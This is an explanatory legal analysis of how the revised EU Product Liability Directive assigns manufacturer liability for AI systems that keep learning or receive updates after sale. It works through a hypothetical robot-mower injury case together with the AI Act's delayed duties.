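# How the revised EU Product Liability Directive treats AI systems that keep learning after deployment

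## What does the Directive change, and in what ways can an AI system change after it is sold?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. It replaces a 1985 directive (Directive 85/374/EEC) and keeps its central idea that the manufacturer owes compensation even if it took every care. The main change is that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, and a manufacturer that can still update its software may be liable for defects that arise after the sale. The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, so there is no case law on them yet and every reading of them is interpretation.

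Many AI systems change after they are sold. Under Article 7(2)(c), the learning clause, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. How long the manufacturer remains liable depends on the manufacturer's control, which can last as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Both the learning clause and the concept of control build on an older form of liability.

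### Liability without fault

A person seeking compensation from a company they have no contract with must usually show fault, meaning that the company was careless or intended the harm. Strict liability, also called no-fault liability, removes that requirement. Under Article 10 of the Directive, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

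If a robot lawnmower fails to recognise a child's foot and injures the child, a fault rule would require the parents to find out how the manufacturer tested the sensors and persuade a court that a careful company would have tested them better. Under strict liability, the amount of testing doesn't affect what the manufacturer owes. The parents need to show that people are entitled to expect such a mower to stop in front of a foot, that the child was hurt, and that the mower's failure to stop caused the injury.

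Even under strict liability, a manufacturer is not liable for every accident. A sharp kitchen knife can cut a finger without being defective, and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11. In recital 2 of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), EU lawmakers justified liability without fault as the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a directive's preamble. They help to interpret the articles but create no rules of their own.) The European Commission's web page *Liability for defective products* describes the aim since 1985 in similar terms, as a fair balance between consumers and producers. The claimant's burden of proof protects producers as part of that balance.

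The Directive eases the burden of proof, which can be heavy for complicated products because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions, as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use (recital 46). Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity, and a claimant who relies on this rule need not explain how the AI system works internally. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

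A manufacturer cannot use its terms of service or any other contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person under the Directive (Article 15).

### What the 1985 Directive left open

The 1985 Directive applied to "movables", roughly all physical things other than land and buildings. Its definition of a product expressly included electricity but did not mention software. A program built into a washing machine was plainly part of a movable, but a program that the customer downloaded, or used on a distant server without receiving a copy, was much harder to classify. In recital 3 of the revised Directive, lawmakers conceded that new technologies, including AI, had led to legal uncertainty, "in particular as regards the meaning of the term 'product'". Law professor Gerhard Wagner noted in a written statement to the German parliament on the national bill that the revision came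 after about 40 years.

The other weakness of the old rules was timing. A manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. This later-defect defence survives in Article 11(1)(c), with large exceptions for software. It makes sense for ordinary goods because the day of sale separates the risks that the manufacturer created from those it could not prevent. A kettle, for example, leaves the factory with the wiring it will always have. If it gives its owner a shock three years later, either the wiring was unsafe from the start or something happened to it in the owner's kitchen, where the manufacturer had no influence.

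The date of sale is a much less useful cutoff for software. The manufacturer can alter a program on a million devices overnight, years after selling them, or leave a known fault in place. If liability depended only on the product's condition at that date, a company could introduce a dangerous error through an update and avoid liability by proving that the error was not there when the product was sold. In recital 50, the lawmakers gave this continuing control as their reason for holding manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after sale, and they named machine-learning algorithms as one possible source.

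### Which products, which manufacturers, which harm

Article 4 of the Directive adds software to the definition of a product, which settles an earlier dispute over whether it counted as one. According to recital 13, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as a subscription service. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover bad advice in an e-book, or mere source code. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which is software but gives the user text, and the recital gives no test for separating software from information.

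The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, even if it has no price. A company that builds a free and open-source component into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that component.

The manufacturer is whoever develops or produces the product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Recital 13 extends this to AI providers as defined in the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI systems (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Several companies can be liable at once. If a care robot runs on another firm's language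 model and a defect in the model makes the robot unsafe, the injured person can claim the full sum from either company. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable.

A company can also be the manufacturer of something it never sells. Article 4(10) counts those who develop a product for their own use as manufacturers, and the Directive also covers products "put into service", meaning that their first use in the Union is commercial and they were never on the market before. A warehouse operator that writes the control software for its own robots could well be a manufacturer. Alex Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog article for small businesses, therefore seems too generous in treating home-made tools that stay in-house as harmless because nobody places them on the market. The article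 does seem right that a tax adviser does not become a manufacturer by drafting letters with ChatGPT.

Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 limits them to these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product that one of its own components has damaged, and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
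- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

If a defective program ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure, the Directive covers the laptop but not any files used partly for work, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. Owners also get no compensation for lost files that they can restore at no cost, for instance from a backup. Compensation includes the financial consequences of covered damage, such as medical bills and lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows it. Januschewsky notes that the Directive removes the old deduction of 500 euros for property damage. People cannot claim for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves, which matters a good deal for AI agents.

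### When the rules start, and where

Article 2(1) originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but Article 21 kept the 1985 Directive in force only for products placed on the market before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. A corrigendum (an official correction) of 7 May 2026 fixed this by changing the wording of Article 2(1) to "after 8 December 2026".

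Which Directive applies depends on when the product came onto the market, not when the injury happened. If an AI system that came onto the market in November 2026 injures someone in 2028, the 1985 Directive still governs the claim, with its old doubts about software. A substantial modification in the meantime could bring the system under the revised Directive, because the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one. The 1985 Directive may therefore stop applying sooner to AI systems that change often than to products that rarely change, such as kettles.

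The Directive takes effect through national laws, which the member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026. Member states have little freedom over the content of these laws because Article 3 forbids both stricter and more lenient rules except where the Directive allows them.

Germany passed its new product liability law in time. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), contains a complete new product liability act. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* on the parliament's website, announced the vote on it for 8 October 2026. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Januschewsky dates its publication in the federal gazette to 27 October. By 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in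 *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, had told readers of a German site for Apple users that from 9 December the law would cover apps and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data.

Austria was late in writing the Directive into national law. Its justice ministry's draft of a new act reached parliament only on 23 October, and the public consultation closed on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website. Until a new act takes effect, an Austrian court would have to start from the country's 1988 act and read it, as far as its wording permits, in the light of the Directive, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Januschewsky advises software makers not to count on the delay and to prepare as if the new law already applied.

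### Four kinds of change after sale

When people say an AI system "keeps learning", they can mean any of several quite different processes, and a court will need to know which one is involved.

- The system updates its own parameters while it operates. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.) Example: a spam filter adjusts its parameters each time its user marks a message as junk.
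- The provider retrains the model and ships a new version. Example: a driver-assistance system receives an update overnight and brakes later the next morning.
- The system stores memories or other context while its parameters stay fixed. Example: a household assistant notes that its owner skips breakfast and uses the note when it next suggests a time for taking medicine.
- A business customer or user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own examples, or connects it to new tools. Example: a clinic trains a general chatbot on its own letters and gives it access to the appointment system.

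How a system changes affects both who is responsible and what evidence is available. A new version has a date and an author, and an expert can run it alongside the old one. A system that adjusts its parameters in operation may have no clear versions, and two copies that were identical when sold can become different as different people use them. Stored memories don't change the model itself, so reconstructing an accident requires the memory as it was at that moment, which the user may since have deleted. If a customer fine-tunes the model, another party is involved, and the question is whether the manufacturer agreed to the change.

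Chatbots and agents built on large language models have mostly changed through new versions, stored memory and added tools. Their providers generally keep the parameters fixed between releases, partly because a model that retrained itself on live conversations would be hard to test before the next customer used it. Updating parameters in operation is more typical of spam filters and recommendation systems. Recital 40 of the Directive refers to the "continuous learning of an AI system", a phrase that fits a self-adjusting filter better than an assistant with stored memory. The Directive defines neither "learning" nor "continuous learning". The most natural reading is change through data that the system receives in operation, which certainly includes parameter updates and arguably includes memory.

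The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and a recital explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a model that never changes after release can still be an AI system. Its provider is still a manufacturer under the Directive, so claimants don't have to prove that a system adapts before suing over it. The Directive's learning clause bears on whether a product is defective. It is broader than the AI Act's wording because it applies to products of every kind and covers any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features". For example, a calendar assistant that gains access to its owner's front-door lock has acquired a new feature, even if it has learned nothing.

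## When does learned behaviour make a product defective?

Under Article 7(1) of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed in Article 7(2). One of these is the effect of the product's ability to learn. Others include its design and instructions, its foreseeable use and the safety rules that apply to it. The effect of learning can count for or against the manufacturer. For example, a driver-assistance system becomes safer if it learns to read worn road markings more accurately.

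Defectiveness depends on the expectations of the public at large, not those of the injured person (recital 30). The same recital separates safety from fitness for use, so poor performance, such as a mower leaving ragged stripes, does not in itself make a product defective.

A hypothetical case shows where learning makes the test difficult to apply. A robot mower leaves the factory with software that keeps it 30 centimetres from the edge of the lawn. Whenever its owner marks an uncut strip in the app, the mower shifts its path slightly outwards, and by the end of its first summer it runs five centimetres from the edge. A four-year-old is sitting on a low wall beside the lawn with one foot on the grass. The sensors detect obstacles in front of the mower but not beside it, and the blade injures the child's foot. The manufacturer has sent no updates since the sale, and the manual warns owners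 to keep children away from the running mower.

That warning gives the manufacturer little protection. According to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer of garden machines can easily foresee that a child might be at the edge of a family lawn.

### Two readings of recital 32

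European Union lawmakers explained the learning clause in two sentences of recital 32. The first is about the public's legitimate expectation that software and algorithms are "designed in such a way as to prevent hazardous product behaviour". That expectation concerns design, meaning the limits the manufacturer placed on learning and the tests it ran before the sale. In the mower case, a court would ask why the software let the distance shrink to five centimetres when the sensors could not protect anyone at that distance.

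The next sentence goes further. A manufacturer that builds a product that can come to act in unexpected ways "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The sentence does not mention a defect or the precautions the manufacturer could have taken.

Read alone, it suggests that harmful learned behaviour is close to sufficient for liability. On this outcome reading, the child's parents would win by showing that the mower learned to cut near the edge and that this caused the injury. A reasonable argument for this reading is that the manufacturer chose to sell a machine whose later conduct it could not fully predict, and nobody else could limit what the machine was able to learn. The word "unexpected" would also add little if manufacturers were liable only for behaviour they should have expected.

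On the design reading, learning is one factor in judging whether the manufacturer built a safe enough product. The sentence about unexpected behaviour begins with "Consequently", so it is a conclusion drawn from the expectation about design. The word "remain" also suggests that the manufacturer is already liable on some other ground and cannot avoid liability by arguing that the product learned the behaviour by itself.

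The design reading is stronger because the articles support it. Article 7(2) requires courts to weigh all the circumstances, and Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove a defect. If harmful learning were enough by itself, neither rule would have much effect in a case about a learning product. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, makes the same point about products in general, writing that liability would be truly strict if every product that caused damage counted as defective, "but this is not the law". The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to choose between meanings that an article's wording allows, but it does not let a recital override that wording.

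Recital 32 still matters on the design reading, because it means manufacturers cannot use the excuse that nobody programmed the harmful behaviour. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, holds that a product's autonomous decision does not cancel or reduce the manufacturer's liability. The paper also distinguishes learning from unexpected behaviour. A processing fault can make a product act unexpectedly even if it has learned nothing, while a manufacturer that trains a product to decide for itself has a weaker case for calling the results unexpected. That last point fits the mower's drift towards the wall well, because the manufacturer built the mower to respond to this kind of correction.

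For many accidents, the two readings lead to the same result. They differ when a manufacturer has taken every precaution known at the time and the product still learns something dangerous. Under the outcome reading, the injured person receives compensation, while under the design reading, compensation depends on how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a product that learns.

### Does the clause cover only generative AI?

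Izquierdo Grau argues that the learning clause should apply only to generative AI, which the paper describes as systems that keep learning from their environment. On this view, systems that do not change their behaviour after sale are closer to ordinary pre-programmed software.

The proposed limit rightly excludes products that can neither learn nor gain features after sale. The clause has nothing to apply to in those products, so a court must judge them on the other factors. But "generative AI" is the wrong term for the others, because generating content such as text or images is different from learning after sale. If courts adopted the limit, the clause would not cover the mower, which learns every week but generates no content. It could also cover a chatbot with fixed parameters and no memory, which generates text without learning from it.

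EU lawmakers have distinguished learning from the environment from generative AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added a list of AI technologies for use in approving the bodies that check high-risk systems. The list places "AI systems that learn from their environment" under machine learning, in a group that expressly excludes generative AI. The list has no bearing on liability, so it is only modest evidence of what the Directive means. Article 7(2)(c) of the Directive is better evidence, since it covers "any ability" to learn and names no technology.

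### Three ways for learning to go wrong

Drawing on earlier literature, Izquierdo Grau divides faulty learning into three kinds:

- **Bad data.** The system learns from inaccurate or outdated information. The mower might record the edge of the lawn in the wrong place because its positioning signal was poor near the house.
- **A wrong decision.** The algorithm does not follow the user's instructions when several options are open. The paper's example is a navigation system that ignores traffic reports and so misses the fastest route.
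- **A badly executed new function.** The product takes on a task that it did not perform when it was sold, and performs it badly. The mower might learn to trim along walls although its blade guard suits only open lawn.

The paper argues that in all three cases the manufacturer or the AI provider can correct the data, improve the algorithm or better prepare the product for new tasks. It concludes that the Directive is right to concentrate liability on the manufacturer.

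This classification helps an expert find an error, but it does not settle whether the error made the product unsafe. A slow route is a failure of performance, and the Directive does not entitle anyone to compensation for arriving late. Learning can also succeed and still create a danger. The mower had accurate data, did what its owner asked and cut a neat edge, but the manufacturer let it optimise for neat edges without a safety limit. That looks like a plain design defect, and it fits none of the three kinds well.

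### How safe must a learning product be?

Legal scholars have proposed several yardsticks for deciding when learning makes a product defective. Izquierdo Grau summarises them in two footnotes.

For María Luisa Atienza Navarro, the ability to learn must substantially reduce risk compared with a human doing the same task. The result for the mower depends on whether the court compares the risks in the situation where the accident happened or the risks overall. A person pushing a mower along the wall would almost certainly have seen the child and stopped, so in that situation the robot is far worse. Overall, however, robot mowers might injure fewer people than hand-pushed ones do. If the overall rate decided the matter, the child could go without compensation because the robots were safer for other people. The test is also hard to apply to tasks that no human performs.

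For Inmaculada Herbosa Martínez and Susana Navas Navarro, a product is defective if the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the unpredictable behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative. The mower would probably fail this test. The manufacturer could have programmed a minimum distance that learning could not change, though this would have left a narrow strip of grass uncut. It could also have fitted sensors at the sides. The test gives experts something concrete to examine, but it brings back part of the inquiry into the manufacturer's care that strict liability was meant to avoid.

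Wagner considers it unavoidable that courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes when they judge design defects. The public is not entitled to the greatest possible safety in every product, and a court cannot otherwise say how much safety is enough. Courts in the member states disagreed about this approach under the 1985 Directive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighs risks and benefits in design cases, while the French Cour de cassation has refused to do so for medicines. The new Directive keeps the wording about the safety a person is entitled to expect, so the disagreement may well continue.

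Ricardo Pazos Castro points out that public expectations change with the technology. People used to older products may be more than satisfied with any product that learns, while others feel unprotected if it does not pick up new functions. According to Izquierdo Grau's account of the argument, a product is not defective merely because it disappoints the more demanding group. This difficulty hardly arises for the mower, because neither group expects a garden machine to become more dangerous with use. It would arise if a mower never learned to recognise children while competing mowers did.

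On the facts given, the child has a strong case under the reasonable-alternative and public-expectations tests, and under the human-comparison test too if the court looks at the situation beside the wall. The choice of test would decide the case if the manufacturer had set a minimum distance and fitted the best side sensors available, and the mower had still learned a pattern of movement that defeated them. No reasonable alternative would then exist, but a court that asked only what the public may expect of a mower near children could still find a defect.

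Suppose that a month after the accident the manufacturer sends out an update that keeps every mower at least 25 centimetres from the edge. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better product, update or upgrade is already available or arrives later. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation and consumer choice (recital 35), and a company might hesitate to release a safety update if the release alone could prove the earlier version defective. The words "sole reason" still allow the parents to use the update as evidence that a minimum distance was technically simple, and then argue that the manufacturer could have included it earlier. Courts also take a product recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption of a defect (recital 34).

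### Proving what the product had learned

To obtain disclosure under Article 9, the parents need only a plausible claim, not technical proof. A medical report, photographs of the wall and the app's record of corrections might be enough. The court could then order the manufacturer to hand over sensor tests, reports of similar accidents and any copy of the mower's map on the company's servers. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

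The court can require evidence in an easily understandable form, and recital 42 extends the duty to disclose to documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. A manufacturer with millions of position readings might therefore have to produce a dated chart of the mower's distance from the wall. The manufacturer can also request disclosure from the family, including their app history.

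It is doubtful that the parents could use Article 10's presumption of defectiveness for obvious malfunctions, because the manufacturer will reply that the mower worked as intended. Once they have established a defect, causation should be easy to show, because the court presumes it if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, and a cut foot is typical of a blade that runs too close to people. The parents could also argue that the defect is excessively difficult to prove, in which case they need only show that it is likely. They would have to give arguments for the difficulty but not prove it (recital 48), and the manufacturer could contest both the difficulty and the likelihood.

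A product that keeps learning may have changed again since the accident. Suppose the family kept using the mower and marked the strip beside the wall as off limits. Six weeks later, an expert who reads out the map would find that the mower keeps well away from the wall. The manufacturer must disclose only the evidence it has. If nobody stored the earlier map, not producing it is not clearly a failure to disclose, so the presumption attached to that failure may not apply. The family would do better to switch the mower off after the accident and disconnect it from the network, so that neither new learning nor an update overwrites the evidence.

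The design reading of recital 32 reduces this problem. An expert can take a new mower of the same model, give it a summer's worth of similar corrections and measure how close to the edge it goes. If it gets as close as five centimetres, the parents have shown that the design allowed the danger, whatever the original mower's map looked like on the day of the accident. If the accident resulted from behaviour that only the original mower had learned, the test may not show it, and the parents would have to rely on the rule for excessive difficulty.

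Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawmakers had especially risky products in mind, such as life-sustaining medical devices. For products that keep learning, this reasoning makes sense only if the defect lies in the shared design, because two units from the same series may have learned different things.

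### The AI Act's delayed duties

A product that breaches a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective only if the harm is of the kind the rule is meant to prevent. In Wagner's example, a diesel car involved in a crash is not defective just because it breaks clean-air rules. Under recital 46, the presumption also covers products that lack legally required logging functions, which could help claimants when a learning system has overwritten its earlier state.

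The AI Act is the obvious source of such requirements. Izquierdo Grau notes that it obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and ensure accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. But these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk AI systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
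| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The August 2028 date matters more for physical injuries, because many uses in Annex III mainly threaten privacy or equal treatment, harms that the Directive does not compensate on their own. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

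Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A child injured in 2031 by a learning toy released in June 2028 might therefore be unable to point to a breach of the AI Act. Learning within the original design would probably not count as a significant change, although the amending regulation does not address the question.

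If the mower counts as machinery, as powered garden equipment normally does, different rules apply. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by a French occupational safety body, describes machinery as excluded from those technical obligations. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a safety component. The amended definition of that term also includes components whose failure endangers people, so a program for neater edges could qualify. Until the new requirements apply, the parents would have to show a breach of the existing machinery or general product safety rules, or prove the defect without this presumption.

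## How long is the manufacturer liable for learning, updates and missing updates?

Even if the parents prove that the mower was defective, the manufacturer may argue that the defect arose only after the sale or that the claim comes too late. The first argument usually fails if the defect is in software that the manufacturer still controls. The second can still succeed in that case, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market.

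### What counts as control

Article 4(5) of the Directive defines "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or adds a component, modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing any of these. It also has control if it is merely able to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through another company.

Under recital 19, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, even if it never does. For example, a company that can send software to a robot mower over the owner's home network still controls the mower, even if it has sent nothing since the sale.

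Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to another company's component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. If the mower has an open interface for weather stations, its manufacturer is not responsible for every station that an owner connects. But the manufacturer does have control over a forecasting service that it presents as part of the mower, even if another company runs the service.

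The Directive does not explain how control ends. A manufacturer clearly loses control if the mower's network module permanently stops working. It is less clear whether announcing the end of support has the same effect, because the company may still have everything it needs to send an update. On a literal reading of "ability", the mower would then remain within the company's control. That reading prevents manufacturers from ending their responsibility simply by announcing the end of support, but it also gives them a reason to cut the connection permanently.

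### The date for judging a defect

The manufacturer's control over a product affects the date as of which courts judge its safety. Under Article 7(2)(e), they consider the moment when the product came onto the market or, if the manufacturer kept control, when it left that control. For a kettle, this is normally the day the manufacturer supplied it. A connected mower may still be under the manufacturer's control when it injures someone, in which case the relevant moment has not yet come.

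Izquierdo Grau concludes that courts must assess such products once they have left the manufacturer's control, which gives no answer for a product that never leaves it. A&O Shearman's *The New Product Liability* (2024), a law firm's briefing for companies, offers a more workable reading, in which courts consider the whole period of control. The sensible end point for that period is the day of the accident, because nothing that happened later can have made the mower more dangerous to the injured child.

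Judging a product's safety as of a later date can raise the standard it must meet. If a mower sold in 2027 injures a child in 2033, the parents could rely on the safety that people expect from mower software in 2033, although the existence of a better mower would not by itself make theirs defective.

According to Izquierdo Grau, Wagner would apply the later date only to software, particularly its security features. Courts would still judge hardware by its condition when it came onto the market. They would judge the mower's rules for keeping its distance by the expectations of 2033, and its lack of side sensors by those of 2027. Article 7(2)(e) refers to the product as a whole and does not distinguish software from hardware. Wagner's limit is still reasonable, because a manufacturer can update software remotely but cannot add a sensor that way. It would not always protect the manufacturer,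 since software can often make up for weak hardware, for example by keeping a mower without side sensors further from the edge.

### Defects that arise after the sale

A manufacturer normally avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this later-defect defence if the defect is due to one of these causes and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

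- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Learning is not on the list, but the word "software" covers it. Recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms in the software that can cause later defects, and the program that adjusts the mower's path is such an algorithm. The mower's map is data, and it endangers people only when the program turns it into movement. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that only the map had changed and not the program.

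The parents may not need Article 11(2). If the product was defective because it lacked a minimum distance that learning could not change, the defect existed on the day of the sale, so the later-defect defence fails even without the exception. The exception matters when a product was safe at first and became dangerous, for instance because an update in 2030 removed a limit that had worked well.

A mower that learns but never connects to a network is a harder case, because its manufacturer cannot control it through updates. But Recital 50 also treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, which would include a learning program installed at the factory. This wider reading fits the idea that whoever builds a machine to learn should be responsible for what it learns. However, it would also mean that control over factory-installed software never ends, even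 though lawmakers justified the exception by the manufacturer's continuing power to intervene.

### Missing updates

Suppose a change in a satellite positioning signal in 2032 shifts every mower's map by 20 centimetres. The software has not changed since 2027, no hacker is involved, and the manufacturer sends no correction. The wording of Article 11(2)(c) covers this case because the mowers lack an update necessary to maintain safety.

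The article refers to safety in general, not only to protection against hackers. The manufacturer could point to recital 51, which is mostly about security vulnerabilities and the updates needed to close them, but a recital cannot narrow the article.

Recital 51 also clarifies that the Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, so an owner cannot use it to demand a correction for the shifted map. But if the manufacturer sends no correction and a mower injures someone, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the mower was safe when sold. Other EU laws, such as the regulation on medical devices, make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life.

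Under recital 51, the manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it, because installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. Article 13(2) separately allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

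These rules are harder to apply when the owner is not the injured person. The parents might, for example, have ignored three notices about an update that would have kept the mower 25 centimetres from the edge. Article 13(2) covers the fault of the injured person and of anyone for whom that person is responsible. A four-year-old is not responsible for their parents, so on this wording the parents' neglect does not reduce the child's compensation. Article 13(1) does not allow a reduction for a third party's contributing omission either, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the sum from the parents.

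The manufacturer would do better to argue that it supplied the update and that the parents were responsible for installing it. That answers a claim based on a missing update, but the child could still argue that the original software was defective because it let the mower run too close to the edge before any update existed.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces the defence to the debate over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament proposed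 an exemption in 1979, and the 1985 Directive included the defence but let member states exclude it.

Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew, so a small mower company cannot excuse itself by saying it had not read the research.

The revised Directive also extends the period over which knowledge counts. Under the 1985 Directive, only knowledge at the time the product went into circulation mattered, while Article 11(1)(e) refers to that time "or" the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but the extension would then have no effect, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control. A&O Shearman also reads the new rules this way, saying that manufacturers can no longer rely on a defect having been undetectable at the outset if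 a safety update could have cured it.

Suppose researchers publish the first test that can show how mowers learn to defeat their side sensors in 2030. The defence that the defect could not have been discovered might succeed for an accident in 2029, but it should fail for one in 2033 if the manufacturer could still update the mower.

Legal scholars disagree about whether learning that nobody foresaw can qualify for the defence. According to Izquierdo Grau's survey, most who have addressed the question say it cannot, because unpredictability is inherent in AI and the manufacturer must accept it as a risk of the product. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, writing about automated vehicles, expected the defence to play a key role despite its strict requirements, especially for learning algorithms.

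Izquierdo Grau agrees with the critics, arguing that a self-driving car decides using data from its own journeys and from the rest of the fleet, which makes its decisions more predictable, and that the remaining unpredictability is a known risk. Izquierdo Grau concludes that a manufacturer cannot use the defence while it controls the product, and that the defence should in practice be limited to medicines and food.

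That conclusion goes too far. The 2022 proposal that the paper analyses already applied the defence to the period of control, as Article 11(1)(e) does now, so lawmakers must have thought that a manufacturer in control could sometimes use it. But the critics are right about most cases of learning. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which is much easier than predicting the exact movement that injured the child. If the defect is a missing limit on learning, a competent tester could have found it before the first sale. The defence is plausible only if the product became dangerous in a way that no known test or monitoring could reveal. A manufacturer that collects data from thousands of mowers will find that difficult to prove.

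Under Article 18, member states may still exclude the defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve the public interest and concern specific categories of product. The Commission has six months to give an opinion before they take effect. According to Izquierdo Grau, earlier exclusions covered medicines and food in Spain, and blood products and pharmaceuticals in France and Germany. If a member state excluded the defence for certain AI products, the same accident could lead to compensation there but not in a neighbouring country.

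### When a change makes a new product

A manufacturer that substantially modifies a product cannot use the later-defect defence for a defect that the modification caused, and a new ten-year period begins. Updates that are not substantial modifications do not restart the period (recital 58).

Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

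- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It raises the level of risk, adds a hazard or alters the kind of hazard that the product presents.

Recital 39 is looser than the article. Under the recital, a change in the intended functions, in compliance with safety rules or in the risk profile would count as a substantial modification, whether or not the manufacturer foresaw it. Where the two differ, the article prevails.

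Under recital 40, the "continuous learning of an AI system" can amount to a substantial modification, and the product then counts as made available at the time of the change. The articles give this limited support. The new period starts under Article 17(1)(b) when someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service, and Article 4 defines both terms by reference to commercial activity. A manufacturer that sends an update is at least supplying software, but nobody supplies anything when a mower learns in a family's garden. A manufacturer could therefore argue that recital 40 contains a rule that is missing from the articles. The family would reply that lawmakers mentioned learning expressly and must have meant the reference to have some effect.

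### Learning that the manufacturer planned

For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act supplies the threshold. Its definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

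Article 43(4) of the AI Act applies the same idea to learning. In the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The European Commission's web page *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description is a better fit for a mower that changes how it cuts the same lawn than for one that takes on a new task.

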